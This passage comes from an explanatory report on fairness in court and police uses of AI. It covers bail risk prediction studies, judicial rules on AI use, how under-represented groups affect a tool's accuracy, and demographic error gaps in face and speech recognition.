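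The fairness theorems apply to this model too. But the study suggests that a court may be able to reduce harm to the worse-off group by replacing a poor predictor with a better one, without deciding which definition of fairness is right.

### Are the judges biased, or just strict?

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of New York City judges to study racial discrimination. The judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, which might reflect a difference in risk. To test this, the researchers needed the average risk of everyone in each group, including those in jail. They estimated it from the records of lenient judges, because the more lenient a judge is, the more closely the people she releases resemble everyone who comes before her. They concluded that two thirds of the gap in release rates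 came from judges treating Black and white defendants of equal risk differently.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, addressed the doubt that an apparent mistake in the bail study might instead reflect a judge's considered preference or something missing from the records. Rambachan worked out which mistakes neither explanation could account for. If a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 40% miss court, and jails others of whom only 30% would have done so even on the most pessimistic estimate, she has jailed the wrong people, however much or little she minds missed hearings. This reasoning depends on assumptions, in particular about which facts may properly affect her preferences.

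On the New York data, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of failure to appear. The test can miss errors by the others. When an algorithm replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes, the results were better than the judges' own. When it replaced them everywhere, whether the results were better depended on how one weighs a missed hearing against a needless detention, so the finding does not support handing over every case. Rambachan's more cautious result seems the better guide to policy, because it leaves room for judges who have information that the model lacks.

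### From a simulation to a courtroom

No court used the model in the bail study. The researchers built it to find out how much better prediction could be. Most courts with a risk tool use something closer to a point sheet. Judges did worse than the advanced model, but that is little evidence of whether they do worse than COMPAS.

The evidence on tools in use is mixed. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a research summary from an American economics institute, 90% of bail judges who could overrule a tool's recommendation did worse than the tool alone. But in a randomised trial of the PSA, the tool alone would have wrongly flagged more people than judges alone did. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the result as shorter sentences and less imprisonment,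 but slightly more reoffending. However, the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, an assumption the New York team worked hard to avoid.

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using old cases with known outcomes. An early experiment by Dressel and Farid found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate than people. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges don't get such immediate feedback either. However, the participants were not judges, and they worked from a short list of relevant facts,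 whereas a judge has to pick these out from police reports, victims' statements and what happens in the courtroom.

The model in the New York study predicts missed hearings, which courts record themselves, so the figures depend much less on where police patrol than arrest figures do. But a model that predicts missed hearings well may predict violence badly, and many courts care more about violence. Since New York's 2020 reform, judges also cannot set money bail or order detention for most defendants, and in effect choose between releasing them with or without supervision. Judges can therefore no longer order most of the jailing that the model would have avoided.

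The results transfer least well to sentencing, where judges aim to punish and deter as well as assess risk. Giving too much weight to the current charge is an error at a New York bail hearing, but a sentence is punishment for the offence, so a judge who sends a low-risk person to prison for a grave crime has not necessarily made a mistake.

The COMPAS dispute only partly supports the claim that algorithms are easier to test and correct than judges. Journalists could count the tool's errors by race, but they could not see its weights, and only the company could change them. Peluso Lopes argues that errors in opaque systems are hard to detect, and that AI can magnify them in a way that human decisions do not. A faulty rule affects more people than a biased judge because it applies in every court that uses it, though a correction would also reach all of those courts at once. Algorithms have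 this advantage only where outsiders can examine the tool and someone has a duty to fix it.

### What would settle the comparison

New York judges now have a tool that recommends whether to release a defendant. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports that researchers at the Data Collaborative for Justice found that judges are more likely to ignore a recommendation for release if the defendant is Black. This looks like bias, but the judges may also have noticed risks that the tool missed, and comparing release rates can't show which explanation is right. A fair comparison of judges and tools requires applying the same measure to both.

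Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a way to measure disparate impact. They use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then compare how often people of different races but equal risk receive a given decision. They tried it on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The usual method, which adjusts for everything the officers wrote down, shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But officers wrote down things like "furtive movements", which correlate with race and hardly predict whether someone has a weapon, so adjusting for them hides part of the disparity. Among people equally likely to be armed, the gap was about 15 points.

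The method has the same problem of missing outcomes, since nobody knows whether the people officers did not frisk were carrying weapons. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong their risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. Large gaps remained even when the estimates were off by half the overall rate of finding weapons.

To settle whether a tool is fairer than judges, researchers would have to test the tool that the court uses. They could compute its recommendation in every case without showing it to the judges, have the court assign cases to judges at random, and compare the tool with the judges at the same release rate. They would need to report both kinds of error for each group and the disparity between groups at equal risk, and to use an outcome that the law allows the judge to consider. Even then, they would not learn what would have happened if defendants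 whom every judge jails had been released, unless a court agreed to release some of them by lot. Few courts would agree, so researchers will probably have only a range of estimates for those defendants.

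## The view that people should decide, however accurate the tool

Many judges and lawyers would not let an AI tool decide cases even if a trial showed that it made fewer errors than judges and produced smaller disparities between groups at equal risk. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that courts, lawyers and legal aid bodies in the Australian state of Victoria unanimously supported a ban on AI in judicial decision-making. Some of their reasons concern defects that better engineering might remove, such as invented facts and bias, but most of those consulted thought that ethical objections would remain even if the technology improved.

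### What a party is owed

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by an independent and impartial tribunal. It doesn't say that judges must be human, because its drafters in 1950 had no reason to. Stolper, in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks autonomous AI systems are unlikely to enter European courts because their use may be incompatible with Article 6. The UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers goes further, holding that the right to such a tribunal "requires access to a human judge".

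One argument for this is that a party is owed a decision on his own case. In its guidelines for litigants, the Supreme Court of Victoria says it does not use AI for decisions partly because AI does not engage in "a process specific to the circumstance before the court". Adam Cole's score describes people who resemble him on five inputs. More data could make that description more accurate, but it would still be about other people. Even if 95% of people arrested in his circumstances turned out to be guilty of theft, no court would convict him without evidence of what he did.

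Judges generalise too. A judge who thinks young men without jobs tend to miss court is relying on a group's record, and probably on a few cases she remembers. The argument for human decisions is more convincing if it is about what the decider can consider. Cole can tell the judge about the job he started last month, and she has to consider it, while the tool has no input for it. However, a language model could read his statement, so this version of the argument does not exclude every kind of AI. The argument is also weaker at a bail hearing than at a trial, because bail law requires a prediction, and nobody can predict what Cole will do without drawing on what other people have done.

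A second argument rests on the duty of judges in Victoria to explain their decisions, which lets the losing party see which argument failed and an appeal court look for mistakes. In *DPP v Harika*, Justice Gillard said the purpose of this duty is to ensure that judges turn their minds to the issues. Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, expects that a language model trained on the law reports could produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses replies that judges exercise judgment, which differs from both predicting an outcome and simulating the text of a decision. If a judge jails Cole because of his score and a chatbot then writes three pages about his missed hearing, an appeal court will check reasons that played no part in the decision.

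But judges often don't know their own reasons, as the 1975 bail study suggests. Cole's point sheet does better by this standard, because five inputs and their weights fully explain the score. The argument therefore counts heavily against language models and secret formulas, but much less against a published point sheet.

The Commission adds that a tool which reproduces patterns in past decisions could stop the law from developing. Under English law, for example, a husband generally could not be convicted of raping his wife until the House of Lords abolished that rule in 1991. A tool trained on the earlier cases would have learned the rule and applied it consistently.

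Judges must also be seen to be impartial. Under the Australian guide to judicial conduct, a judge must "be, and be seen to be, independent" of every source of power or influence. A party who suspects a judge of bias can watch how she treats each side and ask her to stand aside, but the company behind a commercial tool chooses the data and thresholds and may keep both secret. Justice Perry of Australia's Federal Court also sees a risk that foreign states could exert control or carry out surveillance through privately developed tools. These are good reasons for courts not to depend on private vendors, but they do not rule out a tool that a court builds and publishes itself. Whether the public would accept such a tool as impartial is an empirical question, and the answer could change over time.

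Finally, someone must answer for the result. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, a draft published for comment in June, would prevent officials from excusing a plainly wrong decision by pointing to an AI tool's output, its opacity or its hallucinations. This would give officials a motive to check the tool, but it would help a person wrongly jailed only if officials can check it. Whether judges correct bad scores in practice is a separate question.

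### Rules for judges

Judicial guidelines in Canada, Hong Kong and the Indian state of Kerala forbid judges to hand their decisions over to AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommends the same for Victoria. Judges could use AI for support but would have to "continue to turn their minds to the evidence and submissions" and formulate the reasons. The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines of May 2024 state that AI is not used for decisions or for preparing reasons, but the court told the Commission that this statement may need revisiting as the technology develops. The court also had no plans to issue guidelines for its judges.

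The rules differ much more over work that falls short of deciding.

| | Judges may use AI for | Barred or advised against |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Secondary legal research, if they verify it | Generative AI for writing reasons, assessing evidence, or editing and proofreading judgments |
| England and Wales | Summaries, presentations, administrative tasks | Legal research and legal analysis |
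| Hong Kong | Summaries, translation, administrative tasks; legal research with extra caution | Legal analysis |
| Victoria (recommended) | Research, grammar, chronologies, summaries | Deciding cases; probably also predicting outcomes and commenting on draft judgments |
| India (draft) | Research, summaries, translation, transcription, scheduling | Risk scores, predicting outcomes, decisions based on AI output alone |

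Utah, by contrast, lets judges use AI to draft documents. Even within Australia, courts disagree on proofreading, since the High Court planned a trial in 2025 of closed AI programs for editing judgments.

India's draft rules are the strictest on risk assessment tools. They would ban AI scores of how likely someone is to reoffend or miss court, and no authority could relax the ban. Indian courts apparently could not use COMPAS. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a paper point sheet like Cole's, because the draft defines AI as a "machine-based system". The Hindi newspaper Jagran was still describing the rules as a draft in late November 2026. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice advises considering risk assessment tools only "with the most extreme reservations", which falls short of a ban.

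The judiciary's guidance for England and Wales leaves judges to deal with bias in a chatbot's training data. It warns them that the chatbot's answers will reflect the errors and biases in that data, and refers them to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, their handbook on fair treatment. The warning is correct, but a judge cannot inspect the data and can rarely tell whether an answer is biased from that answer alone.

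The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* instead calls for reasonable steps against bias throughout a tool's life, which makes the courts that buy and maintain the tool responsible as well as the judge. Groups the Commission consulted wanted courts to ask whether the training data is relevant to Victoria. A community legal centre warned that court records are likely to reflect a history of legal and social inequality, which a tool trained on them could repeat. The Commission also notes that postcodes and spending habits can act as proxies for ethnicity.

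In *AI Decision-Making and the Courts*, the Australasian guide for judges and tribunal members, Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues (2026) assess AI tools against judicial values, including equality before the law. UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* lists some of the questions they pose for courts, including whether the setting involves high stakes or vulnerable people, and how the court will check, test and evaluate the system. A tribunal that asked the last question about an imported tool would at least find out whether anyone had tested it on local cases.

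UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024, revised May 2025) would have judges verify AI outputs and give parties a chance to contest AI-supported decisions. A party could use that right to object to biased data if they knew about it.

The Indian draft sets the most specific requirements. Training data would have to be accurate, representative and, as far as feasible, free from discriminatory bias, including bias based on caste, religion or language. Before approving a tool, the responsible authority would have to see an assessment of where the data came from and how representative it is. The draft also bans systems trained on "demonstrably biased datasets". Read literally, this ban would be hard to reconcile with letting courts use AI for research, summaries and translation, because language models learn from human writing, where bias is easy to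 demonstrate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, does not ban AI from courts, but it classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital can guide how courts read the law but creates no duty of its own, so Article 6 of the Convention remains the firmer basis for a right to a human judge.

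Developers of high-risk systems will have to train them on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended people and setting. They must also examine the data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties address under-representation directly, since a court could not properly rely on a tool whose developer had ignored the local population.

The Act exempts purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, communication between staff and administrative tasks. It also exempts systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, or prepare for an assessment that a person will make. This second exemption does not apply if the system poses a significant risk to people's rights, for example by materially influencing the decision, or if it profiles individuals. A program that sorts documents by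 type is clearly exempt. A program that summarises the evidence is also preparatory, but it may influence the decision, so its status is less clear.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intended, so a judge who consults an ordinary chatbot may be using a system that the Act does not treat as high-risk. There is also a dispute over whether OxRec, a Dutch probation tool, falls under the Act at all.

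None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, explains that the new date for stand-alone systems, including those intended for courts, is 2 December 2027. The EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervision.

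The same amendment should make bias easier to find. Checking whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently requires data on people's ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, which would include courts.

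### What judges use AI for

There is little systematic evidence on how judges use AI. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, 44% of "judicial operators", a group that includes more than judges, were using tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% reported that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The figures don't show whether someone used the tool to polish an email or to analyse a case. Both use and the number of guidelines have probably grown since.

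The Victorian Law Reform Commission collected examples that range from clerical help to something close to deciding. In Germany, an AI assistant helps judges search through long files. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunal is piloting generative AI to help parties, for example by translating documents. An American judge used a language model to interpret the ordinary meaning of a word. In the Netherlands, a judge asked ChatGPT about the average price of electricity and the lifespan of solar panels, and used the answers in his reasoning. He still decided the case himself, but it is difficult to call ChatGPT's role purely supportive when it supplied facts he relied on.

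A study of 12 judges in the United Kingdom found interest in using AI to proofread decisions, to summarise background information in high-volume courts and even to consider small claims. The judges also hoped AI would help with legal research, but did not yet trust it to do so reliably. Butler (2026) says in *Reimagining justice* that structured prompts and anonymised data help to interrupt bias. The article was published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Anonymising a file removes the name, but the rest of the file may still reveal a person's sex or origin.

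### Delay, and bias outside the decision

Critics of a strict approach can also appeal to Article 6, which guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. Chambers, a legal publisher, reports that India had more than 93,000 pending matters in March 2026, apparently in the Supreme Court alone. It suggests that AI could reduce backlogs by helping with transcription, research and checks for defects in filings. The Supreme Court of India's draft reflects this concern. Courts would have to presume in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who refused or restricted a tool would have to record the reasons in writing. The Supreme Court of Victoria similarly wanted the Victorian Law Reform Commission to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including existing human error and bias.

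If a real bail tool could achieve even part of the reduction in jailing from the New York simulations, some people would be in jail only because the court had excluded it. A court could let the judge see the score and keep the final say, as most American courts with such tools do, but India's ban on risk scores would not allow this.

The principle is also harder to defend in small claims. A tenant owed a 400-dollar deposit might well prefer an automated decision next week, with a right to go to a judge afterwards, to a hearing in 18 months. The Victorian Law Reform Commission accepts that courts may one day want to consider AI-assisted online resolution for some disputes, if they can sufficiently reduce inaccuracy, bias and opacity. It heard that this might suit high-volume disputes that involve little discretion. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people should decide however accurate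 the tool, because it suggests that the Commission's ban, at least for minor cases, depends partly on the present defects of AI.

A ban on AI decisions also does little to prevent bias in the material that reaches the judge. Suppose a tool summarises Cole's file and mentions the missed hearing, but omits a hospital letter that explains it. The judge may jail him, just as she would have on a high score, and she will believe she reached the decision herself.

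Translation can introduce bias in a similar way. Bengali pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she". Suppose a witness describes a quarrel between a female doctor and a male nurse, and uses a pronoun to say that the doctor struck first. A tool that associates doctors with men may write "he struck first", and a judge who reads only the English will blame the nurse. India's draft requires a person to verify translations, which would catch this error if the person knows both languages and has time to compare the two texts.

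The draft also lets courts use AI to decide which cases to hear first. If a tool learned from past schedules in which court staff tended to put off cases brought by people without lawyers, it would probably put off such cases too. Those people, who are more often poor, would wait longer even if a human judge decided every case correctly.

The Commission acknowledges that it can be hard to distinguish supporting a decision from replacing the decider. Many of the people it consulted thought that courts need to be more transparent the closer AI gets to the decision. Colombia requires courts to disclose which AI tools they used in a decision and how, and UNESCO proposed that judges put AI-generated text in quotation marks and cite it. Judges in England and Wales generally have no such duty, and New Zealand's guidelines expressly exempt judges from one. The Commission recommends a public inventory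 of the tools that courts make available, but not disclosure in individual cases, reasoning that supportive uses do not affect the outcome. Cole could then find out that the court had a summarising tool, but not that the judge had relied on its summary of his file.

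## Does scarce data about a group make a tool less accurate for it?

The EU AI Act and India's draft rules both require representative training data. The concern is that a tool trained on few people from a group will be less accurate for that group. This is often true, but not always. Scarce data can reduce accuracy for a small group because the fitted rule follows the majority's pattern and because estimates for the group are unreliable.

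### The majority's pattern

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending only from whether the defendant has an unstable address. In group A, 60% of people with an unstable address reoffend, compared with 20% of the others. In group B, 30% reoffend whether or not their address is unstable. Half of each group has an unstable address, and 95% of the training cases come from group A.

The fitting procedure looks for the predictions with the smallest average error over all cases. With one yes-or-no input, the best prediction for people with an unstable address is the share of them who reoffended. If s is group B's share of the cases, that is

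prediction = 60% × (1 − s) + 30% × s

| | True rate | Prediction if B is 5% of cases | Prediction if B is 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, unstable address | 60% | 58.5% | 45% |
| Group A, stable address | 20% | 20.5% | 25% |
| Group B, unstable address | 30% | 58.5% | 45% |
| Group B, stable address | 30% | 20.5% | 25% |

The rule's estimate is nearly right for group A but 28.5 percentage points too high for members of group B with an unstable address. A court with a threshold of 50% would flag all of them. Checking calibration for everyone together would not reveal the problem, because 58.5% of the people with that score reoffend.

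More data on group B does not fix this by itself. If both groups have equal shares of the data, the prediction is still 15 points too high for B and is now 15 points too low for A. The tool also needs information about when an unstable address matters. Group membership would provide that, but a fact that explains the difference might too. For example, if people in B move often because they do seasonal work, the developer could record the reason for the last move.

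If an unstable address had been related to the outcome in the same way in both groups, the tool would have been right about B without any cases from B. Scarce data therefore biases a single rule fitted to both groups only where the pattern differs between them, but a developer needs data on the underrepresented group to find out whether it does. The same doubt arises when a tool is used in a new country. Dutch probation staff, for example, use OxRec, which its developers built on Swedish data.

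Under-representation also can't explain every racial gap. Black defendants outnumbered white defendants in the Broward County records, so the dispute over COMPAS was not about a shortage of Black cases there.

### Unreliable estimates from small samples

Suppose the developer now estimates group B's rates separately. Of 2,000 training cases, 100 come from B, and 50 of those people have an unstable address. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. For a true rate p and n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 30%, it is 1 percentage point with 2,000 cases and 6.5 points with 50. The estimate from 50 people could easily be as low as 17% or as high as 43%.

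This error can make the tool too harsh or too lenient towards group B. But it does not average out across defendants, because the tool makes the same error for everyone in B with an unstable address.

Small samples also make harm hard to detect. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, and 30% of those in group B. If the test includes only 50 such people from B, a gap of ten points could well be chance. Even if the rate for A were known exactly, the developer would need about 140 such people from B for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A finding of "no significant difference" for a small minority may therefore be weak evidence that the tool is fair to them. The lack of testing by group also mattered in *Ewert*, a Canadian prisoner's case about risk tools, and *Bridges*, a British case about face recognition.

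### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' error rates into three parts:

gap = | difference in bias + difference in variance + difference in noise |

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that remains because the rule is too rigid to fit the group, like the 28.5 points above. Variance is the error that comes from the particular sample of cases used to build the rule. Noise is the error that no rule could avoid with the recorded inputs. A more flexible rule reduces bias, more cases reduce variance, and only recording new kinds of information about each case reduces noise.

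Fitting a separate rule for each group reduces bias but increases variance. In the example this trade-off is worthwhile, because the pooled rule is wrong by 28.5 points and a separate estimate from 50 cases is typically wrong by 6.5. If 55% of the people in B with an unstable address reoffended, the pooled rule would be wrong by less than 5 points and the separate estimate typically by 7, so pooling would be better for the minority.

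In real data, too, a model is not always least accurate for a small group. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. The model made the fewest errors for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died at about the same rate, but the model's error rates for them were very different. Death may have been easier to predict from the notes in some groups than in others.

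### Face recognition

The best-known evidence that scarce data harms minorities comes from face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two widely used collections of face images. This made scarce data a plausible cause of the difference in accuracy, although the companies kept their own training data secret.

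In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of how well 189 algorithms from 99 developers identified people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. False matches, where the software confuses two people, were more common among women and among people from East Asia and Africa than among Eastern Europeans, in some comparisons by a factor of 100. But NIST later noted that some Chinese algorithms had more false matches for Europeans. This reversal is among the best evidence for the training-data explanation, because it should not happen if some groups' faces were simply harder to tell apart.

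NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks current algorithms, still lists under-representation in the training images as a possible reason why false matches are more common for some groups. Failures to recognise someone depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for very short people, can make these failures more common for a whole group, and more training data may not help much.

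Current algorithms vary widely in how much their false positive rates differ between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives examples ranging from an algorithm with about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women to one where no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. These figures partly reflect who is in the gallery, the set of photographs that the software searches. NIST's gallery contains over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gives the software more chances to find a wrong match. A group can be at a disadvantage both because it is scarce in the training data and because it is common in the gallery. The makeup of the gallery matters for police, whose galleries consist largely of people they have arrested.

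### The test of British police searches

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the search algorithm in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In some searches it removed the volunteer's own photograph from the images being searched, so any match was false.

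| Match threshold | True matches found, all groups | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

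At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.1% for white women and almost 100 times that for Black women. A small change in the rate for white women would change that ratio a lot, but the gap of almost ten percentage points is far too large to be chance. At 0.85, the gaps were too small to be statistically significant, but only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

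The gallery was balanced, so Black women's higher number of false matches cannot be due to the gallery containing more of them. The National Physical Laboratory did not examine the training data, so under-representation in it remains a likely but unconfirmed cause.

The person at risk of being wrongly identified is someone in the database who looks like the person in the photograph. If police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Black women would be about 1% of those searched for, but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69% of those searched for and 29% of the wrong candidates, which is still more than Black women because police would search for so many more white men.

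Police leaders had known about the problem for over a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed the change a month later. It would not disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that the tool finds over 99% of true matches at its operational setting. In the laboratory's test, finding that many required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

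The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no mistakes for any group across a wide range of thresholds. A better algorithm can therefore remove the gap without missing more suspects, at least with good photographs. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and clear, but footage from shop cameras is often poorer.

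### Wrongful arrests

American police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after false facial recognition matches. Yu and Wessler list 14 of them in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group that represents some of those arrested. A Kentucky court has since considered another case. One of the 14, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Detectives compared her photograph with the suspect's and thought they looked alike. They did not check where she had been, or tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant.

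Looking at the photographs again is a weak safeguard, because the software has already picked out someone who resembles the suspect. Line-ups have the same problem. In at least seven of the cases, police put the match in a photo line-up among people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness chose the match.

Robert Dillon was arrested in Florida after a line-up and a "93 percent" similarity score from a system that runs Idemia algorithms. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that he lived more than 300 miles from the scene. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, but a judge might take the score to mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man police were looking for.

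Most of the people on the list are Black, but Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white. In 2024, six of the seven people then known were Black, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. These counts are poor evidence of how biased the software is, and the laboratory tests are much better. Black people may be over-represented on the list because of false matches, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because galleries contain more photographs of Black people. The arrests do show what can happen after the software makes a mistake.

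In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective behind his arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge reviewing a warrant application should therefore ask whether face recognition produced the suspect's name and what independent evidence supports the identification. In Detroit, a settlement bars police from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

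Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Nobody knows how many people they have questioned because of a false match.

### Speech recognition in hearings

Automatic transcription has a similar weakness, which matters to tribunals now that the Immigration and Asylum Chamber is piloting it. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical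 phrases, which suggests the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too little speech from Black speakers.

Later systems learned from far more audio but still made more errors on some accents. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria et al., 2023) tested several systems on conversations between people with many different accents. The best one, trained on 680,000 hours of speech, had a word error rate of 19.7%, compared with 2.7% on clear American English read aloud. Part of this gap arises because conversation is harder to transcribe than reading, but within the conversations, all the systems did worse on Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan speakers. Newer software probably makes fewer errors, so a tribunal should test its own product on its own hearings.

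An average error rate also doesn't show which words are wrong. If a witness says "I did not see him on the fifteenth" and the software drops "not", the word error rate is only 12.5%, but the meaning is reversed. Asylum judges often compare an applicant's accounts for consistency, so a wrong date in a transcript can look like a lie. Some software also invents text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases that nobody had said, and that this happened somewhat more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder. An invented sentence reads fluently, so a judge is less likely to question it than a garbled one.

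Human transcribers make such errors too. In *Testifying while black* (Jones et al., 2019), 27 Philadelphia court reporters correctly transcribed only about 60% of the recorded sentences they heard in African American English. Replacing court reporters with software might therefore help or harm Black witnesses. Whichever the court uses, it should keep the audio so that a party can challenge the transcript.

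### What the remedies achieve

Collecting more data helps most when small samples are the problem. Chen and colleagues used census records to predict who earned over $50,000, without telling the model anyone's sex. The model missed more high-earning women than high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40%, but the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. In a separate test on book reviews, they estimated that adding reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the gap. Neither dataset concerned crime, and the study did not address incorrect or prejudiced labels.

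When more cases don't make a tool more accurate for a group, new inputs can help. In the census data, the gap was largest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing these jobs into finer categories. Adam Cole's court could look for the kind of case in which its tool is less accurate for one group, and check what information is missing from those files.

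Reweighting makes each case from the smaller group count for more during fitting. In the example of the unstable address, counting every case from B 19 times has the same effect as giving the two groups equal shares of the data. Among people with an unstable address, the error falls from 28.5 points to 15 for members of B and rises from 1.5 to 15 for members of A. Reweighting may be fairer, but it adds no information and makes the rule depend heavily on a few people.

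A separate model for each group can fit that group's own pattern. But in preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, using separate models raised error rates for both groups, because each model was trained on fewer cases and could not use data from the other group.

Testing by group can put pressure on developers to improve a tool, but it corrects nothing by itself. After *Gender Shades*, the three companies released new versions, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The British police test had less effect at first, because the people who received the results could keep using the old setting. Even the data protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told of the results, as it complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*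 (2025).

The law limits these remedies mainly when a tool uses group membership to decide about a person. Using separate models for Black and white defendants, like using separate thresholds, could lead to a claim of direct discrimination. British law generally doesn't allow direct discrimination by race or sex to be defended as justified, and American law bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Reweighting and testing carry less legal risk because they use group membership only during development, though developers still need lawful access to data on race or ethnicity.

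A tool can use an input that explains the difference between groups, such as seasonal work, instead of group membership itself. But if nearly all seasonal workers belong to group B, the tool is still in effect using group membership.

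## Does leaving out race or sex remove its influence?

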